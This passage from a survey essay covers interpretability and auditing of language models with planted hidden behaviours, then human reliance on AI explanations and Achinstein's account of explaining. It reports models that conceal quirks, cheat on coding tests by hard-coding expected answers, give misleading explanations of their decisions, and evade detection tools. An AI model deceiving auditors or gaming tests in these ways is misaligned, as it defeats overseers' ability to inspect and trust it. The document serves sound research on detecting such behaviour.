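| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all ways of prompting. In text completion, the model continues a text outside any conversation. The investigator can also have the model write the user's next message, or can supply the first words of the model's answer and let the model continue (prefilling). A model trained to withhold information when acting as an assistant may reveal more in these unusual formats. The helper is another language model that writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returns all the results.

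Text completion with a helper succeeded in 58.0 per cent of runs on average, but its success rate varied widely between models. It succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of runs on the two groups of models that had learned their behaviour from documents. The overall average implies a success rate of about 31 per cent on the models that had learned from demonstrations.

Tools that read or alter a model's internal states helped on only some models. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2 per cent to an average of 46.9. On the corresponding models trained on demonstrations, the rate was about 34 per cent with or without the tools. On models with the stronger training, investigators with these tools did nearly 4 percentage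 points worse on average than those with chat alone.

In one of the successes, a model trained on documents had a bias against regulating AI, which appeared when it discussed specific legislation. With chat alone, the investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it found the bias in 8. The autoencoder returned features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the investigator asked about AI policy until the bias emerged. Activation oracles led to 14 successes, and two of the prompting tools led to 15.

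None of the tools that use internal states helped the investigator find the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. With a helper that made the model write the user's messages, the investigator found it in 15 of 16 runs on one model with this behaviour and in 14 on another. The invented users kept claiming to work at Anthropic, which prompted the investigator to compare how the model treated people from different companies.

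### Accurate evidence that doesn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also had a language model that knew the planted behaviour check whether the tools' output pointed to it. Some tools that did well on these checks gave the investigator little or no help. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

One problem was that the investigator often didn't use a good tool, or used it badly. In two thirds of the runs where it had text completion but no helper, it never tried text completion. Text completion reliably revealed some behaviours when the investigator had a helper, but without one the investigator found them in only about 15 per cent of runs. When it could write the beginning of the model's answer, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway.

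Irrelevant information also distracted the investigator. The summaries of test conversations came from Petri, an automated auditing program whose standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. Investigators that read these summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those that could only chat with it, and half of them spent their questions on ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. The summaries raised the investigator's successes from 17 to 41 of 64 runs when the model deferred to users who were wrong, but lowered them from 60 to 37 when the model withheld information to protect animals.

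Steering towards honesty, which adds to the model's activations a direction associated with honest answers, was more harmful. The steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator then pursued these false leads.

Even relevant evidence didn't always lead to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that produced the tests' expected answers without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder produced a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating on tests. In another case, the summaries plainly described a model growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the investigator mistook this for sycophancy.

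Someone who already knows that the model cheats on tests will easily see why the programming feature matters. The investigator didn't know this and had to choose among many possible meanings of the feature. A judge who knows the answer therefore overestimates how useful the output is to an auditor.

The results for the prompting tools show that the way evidence reaches its audience matters a lot. Without a helper, text completion did not help the investigator. With a helper that supplied varied prompts and a large batch of results, the success rate rose by about 23 points, even though the helper added no new kind of access to the model. The tools that read internal states also produced raw output that was too long and noisy for the investigator, so Sheshadri and colleagues used other programs to filter it, for instance by discarding features that described only syntax. They expect the gap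 to narrow as AI investigators improve.

### How much a tool can add

A tool may also fail because it reveals little that the auditor couldn't learn by questioning the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this by controlling how honestly models explain themselves. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each case lists ten facts, and each model follows its own hidden rule, which uses one to four of those facts.

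A third of the models learned to explain their decisions faithfully, a third learned no explanations, and the rest learned to give confident explanations that cite only facts the rule ignores. In one example, a model's decision depends on whether oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is high, but its explanation cites the user's authorisation, the user's trust score and the complexity of the request.

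The auditor saw a model's decisions on ten random cases, sometimes with the model's own explanations or one tool's output for them. GPT-5.1 inferred a rule from this material, and GPT-4.1 used the rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 further cases. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| What the auditor had besides ten decisions | Models with no explanations | Models with faithful explanations | Models with misleading explanations |
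|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the models explained themselves faithfully, an auditor did best by asking them, but misleading explanations made the auditor's predictions slightly worse. Without faithful explanations, only the two gradient-based tools gave consistent gains, of about 3 to 5 percentage points.

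Both tools are forms of feature attribution. A gradient measures how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if its representation of a fact were altered slightly, and relevance patching is a refinement of this. The tools helped much more with identifying which facts a rule used than with predicting decisions. On a measure that penalises both missed facts and wrongly named ones, relevance patching raised the auditor's score from 61.6 to 78.4 per cent for models without explanations. To predict decisions, the auditor also had to know the cut-offs, such as the level at which a risk counts as high.

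Zhong and colleagues examined what the tools' scores depended on. In one scenario, whether a fact belonged to the rule accounted for over half of the variation in the scores from relevance patching. For the logit lens, which translates activations directly into likely next words, it accounted for about 2 per cent, while the identity of the fact accounted for 47 per cent. The logit lens mostly detected that a case mentioned the car's colour, for example, and hardly detected whether colour affected the decision. Karvonen and colleagues found something similar when they looked for statements of cause in the output of activation-reading tools.

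Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let D be the ten decisions the auditor has seen, V the model's own explanation, X a new case, Y the model's decision on it, and W the tool's output. If Acc* is the best accuracy that any method of prediction could achieve with the given information, then

Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

I is the conditional mutual information, measured in nats. It is how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision, on average, for someone who already knows D, V and X. Learning the result of a fair coin toss gives about 0.69 nats. A tool that supplies 0.02 nats can raise the best possible accuracy by at most √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

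A small example comes very close to this limit. Suppose that, before using the tool, the auditor's best estimate of the probability of "yes" is 0.5. The tool gives one of two equally likely readings, which moves the probability to either 0.6 or 0.4. By following the reading, she is right 60 per cent of the time instead of 50. Her uncertainty about the decision falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats, so the tool has supplied 0.02 nats of information.

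If a model has already given a complete and faithful explanation, even a tool that inspects the model's internals adds nothing for a perfect reasoner. The apparent benefit of a tool can therefore be misleading if researchers didn't first find out what the auditor could have learned by asking the model.

Real auditors aren't perfect reasoners, so the limit doesn't strictly apply to their measured gains. They may benefit from a tool that adds no information but points them to something they overlooked. Zhong and colleagues tried a simple program that saw only the ten decisions and took a vote among simple rules consistent with them. It predicted 78.5 per cent of decisions correctly for the models with misleading explanations, almost as many as the language models did with relevance patching. The program had the advantage of assuming the right form of rule, but part of the tool's benefit may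 still have come from making up for weak reasoning about the examples. The investigator in AuditBench, by contrast, sometimes had informative output and gained nothing from it.

### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

All these games rely on behaviours that researchers planted, usually by further training on a narrow set of examples. This may leave traces that natural behaviours don't.

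Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after training that planted a specific behaviour. They ran both versions on the first few words of random web text, unrelated to the planted behaviour, and averaged the differences between their activations. They then added this average to the trained model's activations while it answered unrelated requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model that had learned false facts about baking produced something like a cake recipe. An AI agent given material like this identified the general subject of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only prompt the models, and did over 30 times better on specific details.

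Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace arises because all the training examples share a subject. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, but the model sometimes learned the intended behaviour less well. They conclude that models trained on a single subject may be unrealistic tests of tools meant for ordinary models.

The traces may have been easy to read only because the planted behaviours were so strong. To test this, Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The methods still produced large differences in how easily tools could detect a quirk. Models whose quirk came from examples blended into the developer's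 original training data tended to be among the hardest to read.

Szablewski and colleagues trained another 96 models on the outputs of models that already had a quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 16.3 per cent of attempts on these imitators, compared with 41.1 per cent on models trained directly. Unlike Minder and colleagues, they found that unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk clearly harder to detect in two, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in four.

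The study used small models with harmless quirks and doesn't measure how legible natural behaviours are. It does show that a tool's score on models made by one method is a poor predictor of its score on models made by other methods. The strongest results usually required a copy of the model from before the quirk was planted, and auditors of a real model often have no suitable copy.

Planted secrets also differ from natural behaviours in that auditors can often find them by looking for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the conversation. The parameter names that misled Gemma were in the prompt, so auditors had no such concept to find. Karvonen and colleagues think this is why activation-reading tools did not improve auditors' results on natural behaviours.

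Researchers can, however, test auditing methods on natural behaviours that have been found by other means. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly train a model on overt examples of a suspected behaviour, adjusting only a small share of its trainable parameters. They reason that a model with a hidden tendency towards the behaviour will learn it more easily than a model without one.

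Kane and colleagues tried this method on seven AuditBench models and on natural behaviours. An extensive search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B, an openly available model, claim to have run code it never ran, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When only 5 per cent of the parameters were adjusted, the model's false claims reached 64 per cent of their level when all were adjusted. The figure was zero for the other two behaviours. The method is promising, but auditors must already suspect a particular behaviour to use it, and Kane and colleagues didn't compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

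### People as auditors

AuditBench measures uplift for a program, but many auditors are people. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues gave 200 people the comparable job of deciding whether a model that recognised dog breeds was reliable enough to use. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. For some models, the researchers had planted shortcuts in the training pictures, such as a text tag that appeared only with one class of picture. A model that learns to look for the tag will do well on those pictures and fail elsewhere.

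The researchers told one group of participants that there might be misleading cues and did not tell the other. Some participants saw only the model's predictions, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation: a feature attribution, a measure of how much the model relied on particular concepts, or a ranking of the training pictures by their influence. Participants then rated how willing they would be to recommend the model.

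When people hadn't been warned about shortcuts, none of the explanations helped them detect the models that used them. Among those who had been warned, only the measure of concepts helped, and only when the shortcut was visible, which a slightly blurred background was not. In separate tests without participants, feature attributions also tended to suggest that a model relied on a cue when it did not.

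Much like the investigator with the programming feature, these people could use an explanation to check a suspicion but not to form one. This may also explain why gradients did better in Pando, where the auditor had a list of ten named facts and knew that the answer was one of them. An auditor examining a photograph has no such list of what a program might have detected in it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues for a more optimistic view, that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare kinds of explanation on this task. But even if a flawed model's explanations differ measurably from a sound model's, an auditor who sees only the flawed model's explanations may not notice anything wrong.

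The results for people and programs agree only in part. Adebayo and colleagues tested image classifiers and older explanation methods, whereas the teams that audited the model built by Marks and colleagues had newer tools and mostly succeeded. The investigator in AuditBench was a small model that often didn't use what was available to it. A person with a week might try every tool, or might give up on a hundred pages of feature labels that a program could read in a minute. AuditBench's scoring also favours the program, because it counts ten accusations as a success even if nine are false, and an auditor who gave her employer such a list would not have done a good job.

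A tool's uplift for programs is therefore not a reliable estimate of its uplift for people. To find out whether the two match, researchers would have to measure both for the same tool on the same models. It is more reasonable to expect that people will also struggle to turn evidence into a hypothesis, since the 200 participants did.

### When nobody can check the answer

When developers use these tools in real audits, they describe the results in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's tests and risks. Karvonen and colleagues discuss Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5. In those audits, Anthropic used interpretability tools to check whether a model recognised that it was being tested without saying so, reasoned about the program grading it, or had negative emotions that it didn't express. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic hedged most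 of these findings.

Auditing games can suggest how far to trust such findings, but what they imply depends on how closely the audited model resembles the models in the games. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has a certain quirk, and an activation oracle finds no sign of it in one attempt. Suppose also that the oracle never reports a quirk that isn't there. If it detects real quirks 41.1 per cent of the time, as it did for the directly trained models that Szablewski and colleagues tested, she should lower her estimate to

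(0.3 × 0.589) ÷ (0.3 × 0.589 + 0.7) ≈ 0.20.

If the model is more like the imitators, whose rate was 16.3 per cent, she should lower it only to about 0.26. With a real model, she doesn't know which rate applies, or whether either does.

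## Whether explanations help users decide when to rely on a system

The programmer who reads that randomNum returns 2 to 9 only has to decide whether to rely on that one answer, whereas an auditor examines a whole model. In guidance for designers, Microsoft (2024) says that appropriate reliance happens when users accept a system's correct outputs and reject its incorrect ones. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect outputs, and under-reliance is rejecting correct ones. Many researchers also hope for complementary performance, in which the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

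Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases and a user working alone is right in 70.

| What the user does with the advice | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 70 |
| Accepts a random half and works out the rest herself | 75 |
| Accepts all of it | 80 |
| Rejects 10 of the 20 errors, corrects 5 of them, and accepts the rest | 85 |
| Rejects 10 of the 20 errors, corrects all 10, and accepts the rest | 90 |

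Her score is always

80 + errors she corrects − right answers she spoils.

An explanation that makes right and wrong advice equally convincing may persuade a user to accept all of the advice instead of half, which raises her score from 75 to 80. To score above 80, she has to get better at identifying the wrong advice.

A user who correctly rejects a system's answer may still not know the right one. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a program that sorts images into a thousand classes and is right only 10 per cent of the time. Two users, Avery and Blake, can both tell perfectly when it is right, so both rely on it appropriately. Working alone, Avery is right 80 per cent of the time and Blake 50. With the program, Avery gets 10 + 0.8 × 90 = 82 per cent right and Blake gets 10 + 0.5 × 90 = 55. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*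 (2026) also mentions a person who averages her own estimate with the system's, which can produce an answer that neither gave.

### Seeing how a model works

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people judge a model's advice better when they can see how the model works. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 participants estimated what apartments in New York had sold for. A control group had no model to help them, and everyone else saw the same prediction for the same apartment. The groups with a model differed in whether they saw its formula or only its output, and in whether it used two features or eight.

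For each of twelve apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high.

People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. On ordinary apartments, they didn't follow the model any more closely than the other participants did, although the model was more accurate than they were. On the two unusual apartments, people who could see a formula corrected the model's mistakes less than people who couldn't.

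The later experiments suggest that this happened because the formula overloaded participants with information and took their attention away from the apartment. When a note told participants that an apartment had an unusual layout, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. In another experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who could see its formula then corrected its mistakes better than before.

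These results also limit what we can infer about decisions from a prediction test. A loan officer may be able to work out the bank's score for any applicant without knowing whether this applicant will repay, because predicting a system's output doesn't require judging whether it is right. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, warned researchers against judging explanations by substitute tasks of this kind or by people's own ratings. People's sense that they understand a system is no more reliable a guide to whether they will rely on it appropriately than to whether they can predict its output. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, cite this line of work for the finding that people don't necessarily make better decisions, or notice more errors, with the explanations they prefer.

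Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a flaw in the studies that had found a benefit from explanations. In all of them, the system alone did better than people did, with or without its help, so anything that made people accept more advice would raise their scores. Bansal and colleagues therefore used a system about as accurate as their participants, on three sets of tasks that included judging whether a text was positive and answering logic questions. People working with the system did better than either people or the system alone, but explanations added nothing to this gain. They made people more likely to accept the system's advice, whether or not it was right.

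### Averages over many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. They measured effects with Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On average, people working with a system did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the system, but worse than the system alone when the system outperformed people. Perhaps people who are good at a task are also good at spotting bad advice about it.

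Most of those systems were older programs that didn't generate text. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with a system did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the 171 results that also measured the system alone, people with a system did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the system (g = −0.35). The human checks on the agents' work were small. The experiments also varied a great deal, so the averages are weak evidence about any particular use.

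In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues list human ability, AI ability and the type of task, but not explanations, as the factors that mattered for complementary performance. In the newer data, experiments in which the system explained itself showed larger gains over people working alone, but the review reports no matching gain over the better of the person and the AI alone. Persuasion could also produce larger gains over people working alone. In the worked example, an explanation that made the user accept everything would raise her from 75 to 80, compared with 70 unaided, without helping her catch any errors. Vaccaro and colleagues also treat the association between explanations and larger gains as exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in further ways.

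### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld account for these disappointing results by arguing that an explanation helps with a decision only as far as it lets the user verify the answer with less effort than solving the problem from scratch. Most explanations describe how the system arrived at its answer, which usually doesn't show whether the answer is right.

Their model case is a maze. The system answers whether there is a way through, and explains a "yes" by drawing the path. Finding a path can take a long time, but anyone can check whether a drawn line crosses a wall. As an invented example, suppose a user takes two minutes to solve a maze, gets 70 per cent of them right, and needs ten seconds to check a path. The system answers "yes" for 100 mazes and is right about 80, and the line crosses a wall in exactly the 20 cases where it is wrong. Checking every line takes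 her about 17 minutes. She then spends 40 minutes solving those 20 mazes herself and gets 14 right. That gives her 94 right answers in under an hour, compared with 70 in more than three hours on her own.

A drawn path doesn't always let the user check a system's answer about a maze. If the path is wrong, there may still be another way through, and if the system answers that there is no way through, it has no path to show. Fok and Weld also predict that the method would fail if the user asked which of three exits is nearest and the system drew a path only to the one it chose, because she would have to find the other two paths herself. If the system drew the shortest path to each exit, she could compare them at a glance.

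Fok and Weld take their maze example from a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). The study uses a cost-benefit framework from behavioural economics, in which people weigh the effort of doing the task or checking the advice against what they stand to gain. If reading an explanation is as much work as doing the task, there is no reason to expect it to reduce over-reliance. Over-reliance should fall when the explanation makes checking easy enough to be worth the effort.

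Explanations fail by this standard when the task is to judge a film review. In Fok and Weld's example, a program classifies a review as positive and highlights the passages that influenced it, including praise for the special effects. The highlights are plausible and may be faithful to the program. But the reviewer later complains about the characters and concludes that the film was terrible. To find this out, the user has to read the whole review, which is the task she wanted help with. Highlighting works well, however, when a user asks where Einstein was born and the program marks the sentence giving his birthplace in a trusted encyclopaedia.

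Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters much less than verifiability. Suppose the chatbot had explained its answer about randomNum, "2 to 9", by writing that the function picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2. This explanation would be unfaithful, since the error came from the parameter names. But a programmer could add 2 to 9, get 11, and reject the answer. A faithful explanation would say that the model had relied on the names `max` and `min`, which would make her suspicious but wouldn't tell her the range.

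Fok and Weld support the argument with 29 results from earlier studies. In 21 of them, the explanation didn't let people verify the system's answer, and people and the system together didn't outperform whichever was better alone. In five, the explanation did let people verify the answer, and the two together outperformed either alone. In the other three, including two from Bansal and colleagues, the two together also did better, but the gain may have come from the system's answers and confidence scores rather than the explanations.

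The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided only after the results were known which explanations allowed verification. A stricter test would first measure how long people take to check answers with and without an explanation, then use those times to predict where explanations would help. Some results also fit the argument only loosely. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two earlier experiments, one with tables of data and one with texts, in which non-experts made fewer mistakes when they saw similar past cases, but highlighting the important features didn't improve their performance. A similar case gives the user something to compare an answer with, but it doesn't prove that the answer is right. Fok and Weld can allow for this because they treat verification as a matter of degree.

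Users sometimes have to make a decision before anyone can check whether the system's prediction is right. For example, two borrowers can submit identical loan applications, and one will repay while the other defaults. The loan officer can check whether the bank has the right figure for an applicant's debts, but no explanation lets her check whether the applicant will repay.

### Explanations written by language models

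Language models write explanations in ordinary prose, usually without being asked. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) began with 16 people who answered questions with ChatGPT's help. They agreed with 33 of its 34 correct first answers, but also with 9 of its 13 wrong ones. In a larger controlled experiment, each participant answered eight factual questions with advice that was right half the time. The advice came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) report in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on the wrong ones.

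Palod and colleagues studied how explanations affect people who can't check the answer themselves. They gave high-school graduates problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four of which were wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each group had 25 people. One group saw only the answers, while the others also saw the model's reasoning trace (its chain of thought), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

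| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides improve their judgement. The table supports this for one-sided arguments, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but not for traces. People who saw traces accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones, and 60.4 per cent of their judgements were correct, the same as with arguments on both sides. Each figure in the table rests on about 100 judgements, so chance could easily account for a difference of seven points. People's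 ratings of explanations can also mislead. They rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer in 83 per cent of cases, and the trace in only 56.5 per cent, although a different model had written the argument afterwards.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the value of an explanation depends heavily on the task. They began with visual puzzles in which a panel is missing from a pattern. Twenty-seven people first answered alone, then saw the system's answer, and finally saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 per cent to 49.8 per cent when they saw the answer, and stayed about the same, at 48.8 per cent, after they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. In a second experiment with 100 people, explanations again had no measurable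 benefit over the answer alone.

The third experiment used logic questions from the LSAT, an American law-school admission test. The system was right on six questions out of ten. Each of the four groups had 20 people.

| What people saw with the answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
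| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With the model's explanations, people accepted more of the system's right answers, corrected more of its wrong ones, and scored higher than the 60 per cent the system achieved alone. This is the clearest success for model-written explanations among these experiments. However, the groups were small and nobody answered the LSAT questions without the system, so it isn't certain that people did better with the system than they would have alone. Even with the best explanations, people left more than half of the system's errors uncorrected.

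Without an explanation, people rejected so much good advice that they did worse than if they had accepted all of the system's advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found under-reliance to be more common than over-reliance, although over-reliance gets more attention. When people distrust a system that performs better than they do, even an explanation that merely persuades them to follow its advice will raise their score.

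The verification argument may explain why the model's explanations helped with logic but not with pictures. A reader can check each step of a written argument against the written question, but has to translate a description of a visual pattern back into shapes. However, the experts' explanations were also written arguments about the same kind of question, and they helped much less. People rated the model's explanations as clearer, so those may have been easier to check, but this is a guess without a separate measure of how long checking took.

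More detail can make checking harder. The users interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long chains of thought repetitive and badly organised, and looked for errors by searching the web or relying on what they already knew. Lim and colleagues planted single errors in solutions by GPT-5 and compared six ways of presenting the reasoning. Their 50 participants preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but plain step-by-step reasoning helped them more in finding the errors. The preferred formats also led them to flag sound reasoning as wrong more often. People using these formats could trust an answer highly and have little wish to verify it.

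When people check facts, they can consult sources, which are a better check than an argument. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 80 people judged claims with the help of either a language model's explanations or a search engine. People with explanations were faster and about as accurate, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Showing arguments for and against each claim reduced this over-reliance, but people who saw them were not significantly more accurate than those who used the search engine. People who had both search results and explanations did no better than people who had only search results.

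In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants saw a model's verdict on each of eight claims, along with its stated certainty and two documents on which the verdict was based. They could use the verdict or decide that the claim needed more research. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third had no explanation. Participants used 73.4 per cent of the correct verdicts and 35.7 per cent of the incorrect ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference to either rate. They reported relying on the documents more than on anything else.

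The explanations did make people less likely to open all the documents. In the group without explanations, 83 per cent opened them all, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the other two groups. Skipping documents saves time when an explanation describes the evidence correctly, but is risky when it doesn't. Evidence also has to be easy to reach. Warren and colleagues note that in an earlier study, where the sources were links to other websites, people clicked on at least one only 22 to 28 per cent of the time.

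Two further studies show that people working with language models can do better than either alone, although neither study isolates the effect of an explanation. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an experiment in which people working with a model scored 0.534 on average, compared with 0.484 for the better of the two alone. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers decided whether court cases against defendants who hadn't responded to a lawsuit met a list of requirements. The AI assistant alone was better than unaided reviewers on every requirement. The 2024 meta-analysis found that in this situation, people and AI together usually do worse than the AI alone. Yet reviewers with the assistant did better than both the assistant alone and unaided reviewers on most requirements, and they caught the majority of its mistakes. Checking a case against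 a stated requirement may be easier than most of the tasks in the older experiments.

### One decision or many

All these experiments score a user on whether she accepted the right answers. Fok and Weld think this can be unfair to her. If a system is right 99.999 per cent of the time and she is right 60 per cent of the time, she should follow it when she is unsure, even if it turns out to be wrong in that case. They suggest calling reliance appropriate when the user goes with whichever is more likely to be right, herself or the system, given what she knows. By that standard, a loan officer who treats two identical applicants alike has done nothing wrong if one of them defaults.

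The programmer can learn more about the system over time, and explanations might help her do so even if they don't help with the answer at hand. For example, the system that is right in 80 of 100 cases might give 15 answers about the ranges of functions and get 10 of them wrong. If she learns from one explanation that the system misreads parameter names, she can accept the other 85 answers, of which 75 are right, and work out the 15 ranges herself. If she gets her usual 70 per cent of those right, her total is 75 + 10.5 = 85.5. But if that explanation came with an answer she had already rejected, an experiment that scored only her decision on that answer would record no benefit.

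Fok and Weld limit their argument to help with individual decisions, and accept that faithful explanations may give people a better picture of a system over time. They add that when a system is much better than people at a task, people might learn from its explanations to do the task better themselves. Faithfulness matters for this longer-term learning, because the programmer would have learned nothing about when the model goes wrong from the sham arithmetic that exposed the error about randomNum.

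*AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2019 study in which teams did better when people had an accurate idea of a system's strengths and weaknesses, even though the system itself was no more accurate. It is less clear whether explanations give people that knowledge. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' study, participants practised on ten apartments before the test and learned the real price of each, yet those who could see the formula were no better at deciding when to follow it. Ten apartments may be too few to learn from, and the unusual ones came only at the end of the test. The 2026 meta-analysis doesn't answer the question because its estimates don't cover learning or the retention of skills, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out.

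An experiment on whether people learn from explanations where a system fails would need a second stage in which nobody sees explanations. Two groups could use the same system for a month, only one of them with explanations, and then both could judge new answers without them. The group that had read explanations would catch more of the system's errors if they had learned where it fails, and fewer if they had mainly learned that it sounds sensible.

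## Where the explainer's intentions matter

Someone who reads a system's explanations for a month and decides that the system sounds sensible may have reached the conclusion its maker hoped for. The experiments described so far do not consider this possibility. Researchers can measure whether an explanation helps people predict, audit or rely on a model without knowing what the explainer was trying to achieve. Achinstein, however, included the explainer's intention in his account of what explaining is.

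### What a speaker does in saying something

The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished between saying something (the locutionary act), what the speaker does in saying it (the illocutionary act), and what saying it brings about (the perlocutionary act). In an example from Shahvisi, someone in a chilly room asks whether anyone else is cold. Her locutionary act is to utter a meaningful sentence. She may also be asking permission to turn up the heating, which is an illocutionary act. If somebody then feels obliged to lend her a jumper, that is a perlocutionary effect.

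*Locutionary, Illocutionary, Perlocutionary* (Kissine, 2008) treats "locutionary" and "illocutionary" as alternative descriptions of one utterance, while "perlocutionary" concerns the utterance's causal effects on the hearer. The words alone don't always settle which illocutionary act a speaker has performed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* compares this to seeing someone bow deeply without knowing whether he is showing respect, has indigestion or is looking for a contact lens.

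The distinction is easy to overlook with explanations because, as *Reasons* (2014) points out, the word "explanation" can mean either the act of explaining or its product. A bank's letter lying in a drawer is still an explanation in the second sense, even though nobody is explaining anything.

### Achinstein's definition

Achinstein's definition is about the act. Let Q be a question, such as "Why did the bank refuse the applicant?", and let q be its indirect form, "why the bank refused the applicant". Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering*, quote the core of the definition, which amounts to this:

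A speaker explains something if she intends her words to make it understandable by getting her audience to know that those words correctly answer the question at issue.

An explainer has to intend both a result and a way of reaching it. A clerk who writes to a refused applicant that her debts took 15 points off her score wants her to know this, recognise it as the answer to her question, and so understand the refusal. A clerk who sends her the bank's web address may also want her to understand, but he hasn't given her an answer. Gaszczyk's *Helping others to understand* takes the same view of someone who responds to a question about evolution by recommending a TED talk.

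The definition doesn't require the audience to end up understanding, so a clerk can explain a refusal to someone who remains baffled. The clerk also doesn't have to spell everything out. Achinstein allowed elliptical answers, so "your debts" can be enough for an applicant who can fill in the rest.

Van Fraassen defined why-questions and their answers without mentioning a speaker who wants to be understood. In *The Pragmatic Character of Explanation* (1984), Achinstein argued that his own theory was genuinely pragmatic and that van Fraassen's was not, despite claims to the contrary.

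### Rules for explaining

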